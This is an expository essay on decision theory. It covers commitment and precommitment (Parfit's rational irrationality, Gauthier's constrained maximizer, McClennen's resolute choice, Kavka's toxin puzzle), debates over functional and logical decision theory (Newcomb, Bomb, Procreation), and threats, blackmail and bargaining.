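While she is still in the desert, the traveller has good reason to become someone who will pay. Causal decision theorists accept this, just as they accept that someone who will face a predictor tomorrow should become a one-boxer today. But they think it would be irrational for her to actually pay once she arrives. Logical decision theorists think that if the policy was worth adopting, following it is rational too. Several philosophers argued for something similar before LDT existed.

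### Parfit's rational irrationality

Parfit took the first view. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so the robber can no longer influence him with threats. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality". He thought that, under the Self-interest Theory, it could likewise be rational for a traveller to make himself someone who keeps promises even when doing so is against his interests, and still be irrational for him to keep those promises.

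In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill accepts the position but thinks the label is misleading, because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both. He compares this to a point about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing. Someone who tries to calculate the best act on every occasion may do less good than someone who just keeps promises and tells the truth. A utilitarian can therefore recommend becoming the second kind of person and still say that such a person should have broken some of the promises they kept.

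### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

David Gauthier rejected this separation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He later illustrated the problem with two farmers, adapting a story by David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested both fields together. But once the neighbour has helped him, helping in return would only use up the first farmer's time. If the neighbour foresees that the first farmer won't return the help, each harvests alone.

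Gauthier calls someone who always performs the act with the highest expected utility a straightforward maximizer. A constrained maximizer also wants to do as well as possible for herself, but she cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them. She defects against everyone else. This makes her similar to FairBot, except that she relies on her judgement of people instead of a proof.

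If people could judge one another's dispositions perfectly, only constrained maximizers would get the benefits of cooperation. Gauthier thought real people can judge this only imperfectly, so he asked how accurate their judgements need to be. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0, let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximizer wrongly trusts a straightforward one, who then exploits her. In all other meetings, both players defect and get $1.

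Constrained maximizer's average = $1 + $1 × r × p − $1 × (1 − r) × q

Straightforward maximizer's average = $1 + $2 × r × q

The constrained maximizer does better when p / q is greater than 1 + 1 / r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be fooled. The table shows the averages when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2.

| Share of constrained maximizers | Constrained maximizer gets | Straightforward maximizer gets |
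|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.90 | $1.04 |
| One third | $1.13 | $1.13 |
| 50% | $1.30 | $1.20 |
| 90% | $1.70 | $1.36 |

So constraint is advantageous only where enough other people are constrained too. The requirement is much weaker with the million-dollar payoffs, because the gain from cooperation is much larger than the loss from being cheated. In an evenly divided population, p then has to exceed q by only about 0.2%.

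A causal decision theorist can accept all of these figures, because they concern which disposition is better to have. Gauthier needs a further principle, that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit's robbery looks like a counterexample, since the man had good reason to take the drug, but that does not make his drugged behaviour rational. Gauthier's defenders can answer that the drug stops the man from choosing, whereas the constrained maximizer still deliberates and can see why her policy is good. This answer removes the counterexample but gives no reason to accept the principle.

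In *Rationality and Success* (2013), a dissertation that defends success as the standard for decision theories, Greene corrects one detail of the story. Gauthier supposes that people can see each other's dispositions, but the neighbour cares about the farmer's present disposition only as evidence of what he will do in two weeks. If she expected him to change his mind, seeing that he was now disposed to help would not persuade her. Greene concludes that straightforward maximizers suffer because others can predict their acts, and that beliefs, dispositions and intentions matter only insofar as they help others make those predictions.

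### McClennen's resolute choice

Edward McClennen proposed a different way of connecting the policy to the act in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A "resolute" chooser works out which plan is best, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolve even if another act has come to look better. The traveller sees in the desert that the best plan is to pay, so she resolves to pay, and in the city she does, although nothing forces her to. McClennen wanted an account on which rationality is "a positive capacity, not a liability".

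Greene gives an everyday example in which one person is both predictor and predicted. A runner who can't face her usual four laps of the park promises herself that she can stop after three today. But she knows that after three laps she will probably think it best to run the fourth, so she doesn't believe the promise and stays at home. If she could resolve to stop at three and trust herself to do it, she would get some exercise.

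If intentions are reasons, an earlier resolution could carry weight even after the circumstances that made it useful have passed. The philosopher John Broome describes, but rejects, a practical argument that they are. Its premise is that our lives would go better if intentions gave us reasons to act, and its conclusion is that they do. A causal decision theorist can accept the premise and deny the conclusion, because wishing that something were a reason does not make it one.

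Resolute choice also requires an actual resolution. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. She has made no plan, so under McClennen's theory she should take both. He mentions in a footnote that the theory could instead use what she would have resolved if she had thought about it earlier. He does not develop this idea, but logical decision theorists and Greene do.

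Under Greene's own rule, "inceptive maximization", an agent should follow the plan that would have had the highest causal expected utility at the beginning, which he prefers to interpret as the beginning of everything. He goes back that far because the plan that looks best from a later point can be a bad one. Suppose an agent must accept or refuse $1,000, and two predictors, each 90% reliable, have forecast her choice. The earlier predictor gave her $1,000,000,000 if it expected her to accept. The later one gave her $1,000,000 if it expected her to refuse.

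Before both forecasts, accepting is far better. A policy of accepting is worth $900,101,000 on average, compared with $100,900,000 for refusing. Between the two forecasts, refusing is the better plan, because it can still improve her chance of the million. An agent who chose from that standpoint would give up about $799 million. After both forecasts, accepting is better again.

### Kavka's toxin puzzle

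In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about forming an intention that one will later have no reason to carry out. A billionaire offers an agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If she has the intention at midnight, the money will be in her account by morning, and she is then free to change her mind and not drink the toxin.

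By the afternoon, drinking can only make her ill. If she knows this at midnight, it is hard to see how she can intend to drink. Kavka regarded intentions as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, and the million is a reason to *have* the intention, not to drink. Parfit's traveller faces the same problem, because he cannot sincerely intend to pay when he knows he won't.

Followers of Gauthier and McClennen think it is rational to carry out a plan that was worth adopting. An agent who accepts this view will have a reason to drink in the afternoon. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can form the intention and collect the money. What she is able to intend therefore depends on which theory of rationality she accepts. A causal decision theorist foresees that she will refuse to drink, so she can't form the intention and doesn't get the money.

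Greene disagrees that the puzzle harms a straightforward maximizer. The billionaire pays for an intention, not for a forecast of what she will drink. Under CDT, she should acquire the intention before midnight and discard it afterwards, so Greene thinks she is as likely as anyone to get the million. She would do worse only in a variant where the billionaire pays people he *predicts* will drink. McClennen pointed out a related slip in Kavka's discussion. A device that will force her to drink makes it certain that she will, but does not give her the intention to drink.

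Greene's answer works if she has some means, such as a hypnotist, of acquiring an intention that she expects to abandon. LDT then advises her to take the money and pour the toxin away. If she has only ordinary deliberation, her intention at midnight depends on what she foresees herself doing in the afternoon. The puzzle is then much like the hitchhiker's, and LDT advises her to drink.

### Acting as if already committed

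Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to argue for LDT. If agents who follow either standard theory knew in advance about the transparent boxes, they would commit to leaving box A behind. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had made the commitment.

People who have never heard of LDT often find this reasoning natural. Schwarz, on the blog page *Posts on: Decision Theory*, reports that when he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers reasoned like evidential decision theorists. The others argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million is there. After some discussion, many agreed that the same reasoning supports taking only box B when both boxes are transparent, though EDT advises against it.

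Schwarz agrees that an agent should commit herself if she can do so before the prediction. But he describes a commitment as effectively turning her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything. This fits the causal decision theorists' reply that the early and late decisions are different decisions, so even if the early one was right, the late one may not be.

Even if it is rational to commit to a policy, a logical decision theorist needs a reason to judge the decision to follow it the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who act as though they had committed end up with more money. They say this argument from utility also gives the precommitment argument "its teeth".

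### Do followers of LDT end up richer?

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a 99% accurate predictor, an FDT agent averages $990,010 and a CDT agent $11,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think everyone should agree that hearing a beloved daughter followed FDT would be good news. They add that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children for the children's own good.

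MacAskill answers that the theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on what the world is like and on what he knows that she does not. If he knew what a long-dead predictor had put in her boxes, he would want her to take both. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow anything else. He also doubts that any of these theories would be the most useful procedure for a real person, because their calculations are too demanding to perform at every moment. He is glad to rely on rough rules of thumb.

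In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz points out that which theory does better depends on how one measures success. Suppose a CDT agent and an FDT agent each see two full boxes. The CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000 and the FDT agent with $1,000,000. FDT agents are richer on average only because they see two full boxes more often. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours if they followed FDT, but he does not think this makes FDT's advice correct. He would rather build a CDT agent who cares about other people.

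Evidential decision theorists had used a similar argument from winnings against CDT, but it also counts against EDT. Gibbard and Harper noted that if the agent can see inside box B before she chooses, followers of EDT also take the extra $1,000 and also tend to be poor. FDT agents avoid this outcome because they leave the $1,000 behind in both versions. The argument applies to unselfish agents too. In Greene's example, the $1,000 and the $1,000,000 would both go to the same effective charity, and a utilitarian who always performs the best available act can expect the charity to get only $1,000.

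Gibbard and Harper argued that two-boxers end up poor because the predictor rewards irrationality. Lewis agreed, saying that "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards anyone it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. Greene makes the same point about the hitchhiker. If a CDT traveller has a conscience that would torment her for cheating, CDT recommends paying, and a driver who is a good judge of character will give her a lift. The driver has then rewarded a rational person, and would leave behind anyone who was going to keep the money, including someone who would keep it through faulty reasoning.

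This reply refutes the suggestion that the predictor is hostile to rational people as such, but it doesn't show that one-boxing is rational. If two-boxing is the rational act, a predictor who rewards expected one-boxers rewards people for being about to act irrationally, even if she has no opinion about rationality. Greene accepts that someone might have independent grounds for thinking that two-boxing is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares's more limited claim is therefore safer. They claim that the charge that a problem rewards irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, so it can't support that conclusion.

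### Which problems are fair?

Any theory does badly if someone sets out to punish its followers. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, and FDT agents would get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim superiority for FDT only when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the problem is fair, meaning that the outcome depends only on her behaviour. They count Newcomb's problem as fair, but it would become unfair if the predictor left the box empty because it scanned the agent's brain and found that she followed CDT.

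Schwarz objects that "depends" hides the original disagreement. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. If it means that the outcome would have been different if she had acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the agent's winnings also depend on the contents of box B, which she can't control. Schwarz accepts that on one reading FDT agents do better in the long run in many fair problems, but he considers that reading tailored to FDT.

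MacAskill also thinks the claim begs the question. Each theory advises the act with the highest expected utility by its own definition, so defenders of each can say that their theory does best. Sjölander finds the same fault on both sides of the wider debate. He quotes the causal decision theorist Joyce saying that CDT "has it right" about Newcomb's problem, and Levinstein and Soares saying that CDT gets it wrong. Neither claim comes with a formal standard for what counts as right.

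Demski offers such a standard in his replies to MacAskill, the one UDT uses for a single agent. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility at the start of the tree of choices and chance events. He adds that this setting needs no definition of fairness, because such a tree cannot describe a problem that punishes an agent for her theory. But the standard evaluates policies from before the agent has observed anything, which a causal decision theorist refuses to do. MacAskill replies that he does not find the standard compelling and that the 2017 paper never mentions it.

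### Bomb

MacAskill's main counterexample to FDT is a case in which following the best policy is fatal. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and if she takes it, she will certainly burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would choose. It put a bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right, and nothing in Left if it expected her to take Left. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. It left a note explaining that it had expected her to take Right and so had put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

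CDT and EDT tell her to pay the $100. FDT tells her to take Left. If her procedure's output for this situation were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen Left too, and there would have been no bomb. Suppose that she would pay D dollars to avoid burning to death:

Expected loss from a policy of taking Left = D / 10²⁴

Expected loss from a policy of taking Right when she sees a bomb = about $100

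Taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than $10²⁶. This depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. If it were right only 99% of the time, taking Left would be the worse policy whenever D was more than $9,900, and according to FDT, she should then take Right.

MacAskill thinks no theory should recommend Left. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: if an agent is certain what state the world is in and what she would get from each act, she should choose the act that gives her the most. He thinks a similar principle would hold for near certainty, even if nobody is ever completely certain of such things.

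A traveller who pays the driver also violates this principle, because she knows that she is in the city and that paying will leave her $1,000 poorer.

| | Hitchhiker in the city | Agent who sees the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of following the policy now | $1,000 | Her life |
| What the policy was meant to secure | A lift worth $1,000,000 | A saving of $100 |
| Chance of being in this position, given the policy | 99% | 1 in 10²⁴ |

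Bomb seems so much worse because the agent who takes Left gives up her life for a small benefit that she did not receive and never can, whereas the traveller pays a small sum for a large benefit that she did receive.

Demski defends taking Left. He compares the agent to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. The problem implies that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. He thinks a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and that a theory should be judged on how its followers do across the whole process. If the story were only about a box with a bomb and a box that costs $100, FDT would also recommend Right.

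The comparison with gambling overlooks that the agent can still save her life by paying $100, whereas the gambler has already lost her money. Demski can reply that an agent who would abandon her policy at this point would almost certainly have found a bomb and had to pay. This is true, but it concerns the value of her policy, and MacAskill is asking about the choice she now faces.

Another reader doubted the predictor instead of the theory. Someone who sees a bomb where a nearly perfect predictor should have left none has strong evidence that the predictor is less reliable than that. If the agent values her life at $1,000,000, Right is the better policy as long as she thought, before the forecast, that there was at least a one in 5,000 chance that the predictor would place the bomb at random. A real agent would surely have at least that much doubt, so a sensible follower of FDT would probably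 survive anything resembling this case. But MacAskill stipulates that the failure rate is correct, and a theory that gives the wrong answer in an imaginary case may still be wrong.

Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, conceded more. He asked what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty box, she faces a different decision from an agent who sees a bomb, and UDT lets the agent who sees the bomb take Right. If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, an agent who sees one cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she is selfish and cares only about whichever of the two she is. If she is simulated, she will vanish as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right.

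UDT cannot give this answer, because it evaluates whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". It therefore makes an agent care about her copies even if she doesn't want to. Wei Dai thought this could be a problem for humans, who may well have selfish values of this kind, but not for AI systems, since nobody needs to build them with such values. Another commenter suggested that such a person would have wanted to commit to Left before opening her eyes, and Wei Dai agreed. But she could answer that she had made no such commitment, and he was not sure how to reply.

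His argument uses uncertainty about who one is to defend taking Right. Neal used the same kind of uncertainty to show how a CDT agent might take one box when a predictor simulates her. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* proves that CDT cannot recover every good policy this way, without evaluating policies. The paper constructs a problem in which CDT does not support the policy that is best in advance, whatever reasonable theory of such uncertainty the agent adds to it.

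### Procreation

Schwarz gives a counterexample that doesn't involve a predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Schwarz argues that, under FDT, the man should have children. Had FDT recommended against it, his father would probably have followed that recommendation, and the man would not exist. For illustration, suppose that existing is worth $1,000,000 to him and that the misery of having children would reduce that by $600,000. Then FDT recommends having children if there is more than a 60% chance that he would not exist otherwise. He ends up with a life worth $400,000. A CDT follower with the same father would stay childless and have a life worth $1,000,000.

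A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that the story is impossible if sons always decide as their fathers did. Each father would have had children only because of what his own father did, but the line must begin with someone who had no such father. That man would have had no reason to have children, so none of the others would exist. Schwarz answered that he had not assumed a perfect correlation, so the situation can arise.

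Calling Procreation unfair does not help FDT's defenders much either. The man's existence depends on his father's act rather than his own, but in the prisoner's dilemma with a twin, the agent's winnings also depend on what someone else does. FDT links the two agents in both cases through the decision procedure they share, so it is difficult to say why Procreation is unfair if the twin dilemma is fair.

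The reader also claimed that FDT does better if the correlation is imperfect, because its followers are more likely to exist. Schwarz could see no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better. In the desert, travellers who refuse to pay die, and anyone comparing the two policies can count the deaths. In Procreation, the people who lose out under a policy of childlessness are never born, so a survey of everyone who faces the choice would find only that the childless are happier. To defend FDT's answer, one must therefore hold that the man should treat his own non-existence as a loss to avoid, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that.

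Schwarz assumes that the man's reasoning shares its output with his father's. A defender of FDT could deny this in most realistic versions of the case, since few fathers decide by FDT and a son's circumstances are rarely the same as his father's. FDT would then give its answer in fewer cases, but the answer would be no more plausible in the one Schwarz describes.

### Acts or policies?

MacAskill and Demski can agree on every number in Bomb. They disagree about which people to compare.

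| People compared | If they take Left | If they take Right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, from before the forecast | Almost all lose nothing | Almost all lose $100 |
| Only those who find a bomb in Left | All burn to death | All lose $100 |

Someone who thinks rationality evaluates policies will look at the first row, and someone who thinks it evaluates acts will look at the second. Schwarz explicitly chooses the second. He thinks a theory is better tested by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, than by its followers' average wealth. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He admits that he cannot prove his test is the right one.

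Greene tries to settle the matter by asking what a theory of rationality is for. In his view, philosophers usually construct one by starting from principles that seem obvious and accepting whatever results follow. Guaranteed Payoffs is one such principle. Another, which Schwarz formulates to express the simplest argument for two-boxing, is that an agent should not choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would make her better off. Greene instead starts from results. He holds that decisions are rational if they reliably produce what the agent values, given what she believes, roughly as a good method of forming beliefs reliably produces true ones.

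If Greene is right, rationality helps explain events. We can predict that rational people will tend to do better than irrational people with equally accurate beliefs, and that rules that produce success will spread, given enough time and a varied enough environment. A defender of CDT has to say that in some common situations, such as bargaining or applying for parole, rational people can expect to do worse because others can tell how they will act.

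But reliability has to be measured over some group of cases. Taking Left is extremely reliable among everyone whose choice the predictor forecasts, but it never succeeds among people who see a bomb. Greene chooses the larger group when he evaluates plans from the beginning of everything. A causal decision theorist who also cares about success can choose the smaller one. Greene's theory explains why someone might prefer policies, but it doesn't give a neutral reason for preferring them.

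MacAskill prefers a "global" version of CDT, which evaluates acts, characters, rules and decision procedures alike by their expected effects. On this view, a traveller should be the kind of person who pays, even though paying is the wrong act. He suggests that much of FDT's appeal comes from the question of what sort of agent to become, which academic decision theorists have neglected. He also objects that the 2017 paper compares FDT with CDT as if they answered the same question, when FDT seems to identify a good decision procedure and CDT a right act.

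Demski thinks that distinguishing these levels clarifies the disagreement without resolving it. He holds that the best procedure should follow the best policy, and that the best policy should consist of the best acts. A theory on which a procedure is good but the acts it produces are wrong does not settle how the agent should decide. He also notes that if everything is open to evaluation, so is "the output of this procedure for this input". Evaluating that output gives FDT's answers, even by causal standards, if changing it would also change the predictor's forecast.

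The best plan and the best act can also conflict within CDT. In a case that Schwarz calls Middle Knowledge, an agent can go through a left door to a box containing $7, or through a right door to a room with a black box and a white box, of which she must take one. A psychologist has predicted which of these two she would take, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. The agent is sure the prediction is right but has no idea which box she would take. CDT values "right door, then black" and "right door, then white" at $5 each, so the best complete plan is to take the $7. Yet it values the act of going through the right door at $10, because whichever box she then takes will be the full one. The plan with the highest causal expected utility therefore tells her to go left, even though going right is the act with the highest causal expected utility. So evaluating plans instead of acts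 is not an improvement in itself. An LDT agent would value either plan for the right-hand room at $10, because she treats the psychologist's prediction as depending on her plan.

LessWrong contributors continued the dispute in "Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems" in August 2025 and "Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as 'commitment theory'" in July 2026.

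Many people would like to pay the driver and also take Right in Bomb. To do both consistently, they need a reason that applies to only one of the cases. One such reason is doubt about the predictor, because paying is a good policy even if the driver is only slightly better than chance, while taking Left is a good policy only if the predictor is almost infallible. Another is gratitude, which gives the traveller a reason to pay someone who saved her life but doesn't give anyone a reason to take Left. The size of the sacrifice doesn't separate the cases, because expected utility already takes it into account. An appeal to Wei Dai's selfish agent doesn't either, because she would refuse to pay the driver for the same reason that she takes Right.

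## Which commitments can backfire?

The traveller gets her lift because the driver can rely on her to carry out her policy. But an agent who always carries out her policy may carry out a threat that has already failed, or defy a threat when doing so will get her killed. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) used cases of this kind against Gauthier's principle that if it was rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

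### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

Parfit imagines two men on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats. He has a bomb, and he plans to enslave the other by threatening to blow them both up. The other man can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in. He does so, reasonably expecting that nobody will bother to threaten him. Then the man with the bomb has a momentary lapse and threatens to set it off unless he gets a coconut.

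If the threat-ignorer refuses, both men will die. Parfit considers three versions of Gauthier's principle, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if:

- (A) the agent acquired it because she reasonably believed that it would make her life go better;
- (B) she still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better;
- (C) she has reason to believe that having it is making her life go better now.

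Gauthier once accepted (A) and its conclusion that the man should refuse and die. He later moved to (B), because the threat shows the man that becoming a threat-ignorer was a mistake. Parfit then changes the story so that the man would already have died if he had not become a threat-ignorer. The disposition has still done him more good than harm, so under (B) he should keep the coconut and die. This is especially hard to accept if, as Parfit adds, a rescue party has just landed and the man would soon be free.

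Only (C) requires the man to hand over the coconut in every version. But Parfit points out that (C) also undermines Gauthier's defence of promise-keeping. Trustworthiness helps an agent while she negotiates. Once the other side has done its part, she may be better off untrustworthy, if only long enough to break her word.

| Principle | Man threatened over the coconut | Same man, if the disposition once saved his life | Hitchhiker in the city |
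|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Refuses and dies | Refuses and dies | Pays |
| (B) | Hands it over | Refuses and dies | Pays |
| (C) | Hands it over | Hands it over | Keeps the money |

LDT gives the same answer as (A) in these cases if lapses are rare enough. Suppose slavery is as bad for the man as losing $500,000, and death as bad as losing $1,000,000. If a policy of giving in makes slavery certain, a policy of ignoring threats is better as long as the chance of a fatal lapse is below one half. LDT then recommends that he keep refusing even after hearing the threat, just as it recommends taking Left in Bomb.

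### Why a failed threat differs from a promise

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, had already argued that threats and promises need different treatment. In his example, a farmer and her neighbour share the upkeep of a lane connecting both farms to the public road. The neighbour decides to stop contributing, because the farmer will have to maintain her part of the lane anyway. She threatens to let it fall into ruin if he stops.

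A threat, as Gauthier uses the word, commits the speaker to a response that would hurt her as well as the other party. "If you don't help with my harvest, I won't help with yours" is not a threat in this sense, because withholding help would not hurt the speaker.

Suppose the lane is worth $3,000 a year to each farm and costs $1,000 a year to maintain. If they split the cost equally, each gains $2,500. If the farmer pays for everything, she gains $2,000 and her neighbour gains $3,000. If she carries out her threat, neither gains anything.

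| | Result if she had made no commitment | Result if she carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker's promise, after the lift | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| Farmer's threat, after the neighbour ignores it | $2,000 | $0 |

When the time comes to keep a promise, the other side has already done its part, whereas a threat only has to be carried out if it has failed. Gauthier's rule is that an agent should carry out a commitment only if this leaves her better off than she would have expected to be without any commitment. Under this rule, the traveller pays the driver, but the farmer goes on maintaining the lane despite her threat. If she can foresee this, she cannot make the threat sincerely.

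The rule offers one way to pay the driver and still take Right in Bomb. A commitment to paying leaves the traveller far better off than she would be without it. The other agent's commitment to taking Left makes her burn to death, when she would otherwise have lost $100.

LDT makes no such distinction between promises and threats. If a policy of carrying out the threat would deter the neighbour with probability s, it is worth $2,500 × s, compared with $2,000 for never threatening. The farmer should adopt the policy if s is above 0.8. If the threat then fails, she should let the lane go.

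Gauthier once held a similar view. He defended deterrence, including nuclear deterrence, by arguing that someone who had good reason to make a threat also has good reason to carry it out, but he withdrew this defence in 1994. When a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it was a mistake, and she would be ignoring this if she carried it out. Someone whose promise has brought the other side's help has not learned that making the promise was a mistake.

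However, Gauthier found that his new rule was too strict about risky promises. In one of his examples, exchanging help is worth 8 to an agent with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, while getting no help is worth 5. An unconditional promise to return help is therefore worth 6.4 to her. But if she is unlucky, keeping the promise leaves her with 0 instead of 5, so under the rule she should back out. The other person can foresee this and expects 8 on average from helping her and 9 from not helping, so he doesn't help.

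To allow such promises, Gauthier lets an agent compare her whole policy with having no policy at all. Suppose the farmer makes the same threat to ten neighbours on ten lanes. She gains $500 from each of the nine who give in, and carrying out the threat against the tenth costs her $2,000. She is still $2,500 ahead, so it is rational to carry out the threat.

Even with this change, Gauthier rules out what he calls apocalyptic threats. Carrying one out would bring disaster on the person who made it, and no gains from the rest of her policy could make up for that. LDT has no such limit, and can recommend an apocalyptic threat if the chance of having to carry it out is small enough. Gauthier also suggests that threats might be pointless among fully rational people, who could adopt a policy of resisting them.

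### Refusing blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which a policy of refusing to pay prevents the threat. A blackmailer has information that would cost both him and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. He can start a computer program that publishes it unless the agent sends him $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, he cannot stop it himself. He doesn't want to be exposed, so he starts it only if he predicts she will pay.

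An agent who follows CDT or EDT will pay if she receives the demand, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. Before he made his prediction, either agent would have paid to bind herself to refuse.

An FDT agent supposes that her procedure outputs "refuse" when she receives the demand. A perfect predictor would then have left the program alone, so refusing costs her nothing and paying costs $1,000. She would refuse, so the blackmailer never threatens her.

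A CDT agent therefore pays the blackmailer but ignores the letter about termites. Paying the blackmailer stops his program, whereas paying in response to the letter would not get rid of any termites.

FDT does not recommend refusing every blackmailer. Let *a* be the chance that a blackmailer threatens an agent who would pay, and *b* the chance that he threatens one who would refuse.

Average loss from a policy of paying = $1,000 × *a*

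Average loss from a policy of refusing = $1,000,000 × *b*

Refusing is better only if *b* is less than a thousandth of *a*. If he always threatens payers and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent will then refuse even with the demand in her hand, although she knows that this time he has made a mistake and the information will come out. If he makes this mistake 0.11% of the time, refusing costs $1,100 and she pays. (The 2017 paper gives this figure as 0.011%, apparently a slip.)

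This condition is much more demanding than the hitchhiker's. The hitchhiker should pay even if the driver judges people only slightly better than chance, whereas the blackmailed agent should refuse only if the blackmailer almost never threatens people who would refuse. This is because the hitchhiker risks $1,000 to gain $1,000,000, while the agent who refuses blackmail risks $1,000,000 to save $1,000. If the blackmailer sends the same demand to everybody, *a* and *b* are equal and FDT recommends paying, unless paying would invite further demands.

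Arbital draws a comparison with a central bank that says it will not rescue large banks that take reckless risks. The central bank benefits if people believe this. But when a large bank is about to fail, rescuing it looks much more convenient than refusing, and financial markets are good at predicting what the central bank will do. In practice its reputation matters too, because one rescue leads people to expect another.

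### Extortion by and against LDT agents

An agent that resists blackmail may still blackmail others. Arbital adds a third move, "nuke", to the prisoner's dilemma. If either player uses it, both lose $100. Suppose the other payoffs are $3, $2, $1 and $0, and an LDT agent moves after seeing a CDT agent's move. The LDT agent adopts the policy "defect if the first player cooperates, and otherwise nuke". A CDT agent that can predict this policy will cooperate and get $0, while the LDT agent gets $3.

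A cleverer agent could do the same to the LDT agent by working out which policy she would choose and nuking unless she would cooperate unconditionally. She finds that she would lose $100 under every other policy, so she surrenders.

The FDT agent in the blackmail story was safe because the blackmailer would leave her alone if he predicted that she would refuse. If he had already committed to punishing refusal, she would pay under the same formula. According to Arbital, LDT agents should agree to trades that benefit both sides and resist mutually destructive threats, but nobody has derived this behaviour from the theory in a general way. Arbital calls this the open problem of finding a "no-blackmail equilibrium".

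### How does an agent tell a fair offer from extortion?

Gauthier's definition of a threat separates the clearest cases. It counts the blackmailer's demand as a threat because publishing the information would harm the blackmailer, but it doesn't count the driver's, because leaving a non-payer behind saves the driver trouble. LDT can separate these cases without the definition, because a policy of refusing to pay would leave the traveller without a lift but would prevent the blackmail.

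It is harder to classify a high price for a lift as either extortion or a hard bargain. Suppose the trip costs the driver $100 and he asks for $900,000. Driving away would now hurt him too, because he would lose a profitable trade. If nothing can change his price, under LDT the traveller should pay it. But if he sets the price by predicting the most she would agree to, a policy of refusing to pay more than $1,000 gets her home for $1,000. Whether the $900,000 price is extortion depends on how the two ought to divide the benefit, and the LDT formula contains no rule for that.

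In the Ultimatum Game, which economists use to study this question, a proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a responder accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. A CDT responder accepts $1, since it is better than nothing. Suppose instead that the responder follows LDT, and she knows that the proposer follows CDT and is certain she follows LDT. She can then reject any offer below $9, so he offers her $9. But the same policy does not help two LDT agents who each want $9.

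Arbital reports Yudkowsky's suggestion for that case, which is that a responder should always accept an offer she considers fair, and accept a worse one with a probability just low enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. Suppose the sum is $100 and she thinks an equal split is fair. If the proposer demands d dollars, where d is more than 50, she accepts with probability (50 / d)^1.01.

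| Proposer demands | Chance she accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100% | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| $60 | 83% | $49.90 | $33.30 |
| $70 | 71% | $49.80 | $21.40 |
| $90 | 55% | $49.70 | $5.50 |

Under this rule, a greedy proposer does slightly worse than a fair one, and a small disagreement about fairness seldom ruins the deal, but some worthwhile deals still fail. The rule also takes the fair split as given. According to Arbital, nobody can yet derive that split from first principles, and doing so may be impossible. LDT can therefore explain why an agent should defend a fair share, but not what that share is.

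### The commitment race

Commitments are most dangerous when both sides have already fixed their demands. Suppose Ann and Ben can divide $100 if their demands total no more than that, and otherwise get nothing. If each irrevocably demands $60, both get nothing, although either would have accepted $40 after learning that the other could not back down.

Now suppose each can either commit to $60 at once or wait and find out what the other has done. If both wait, they split the money equally. If only one waits, that person accepts $40. The table lists Ann's result first.

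| | Ben waits | Ben commits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann waits | $50, $50 | $40, $60 |
| Ann commits | $60, $40 | $0, $0 |

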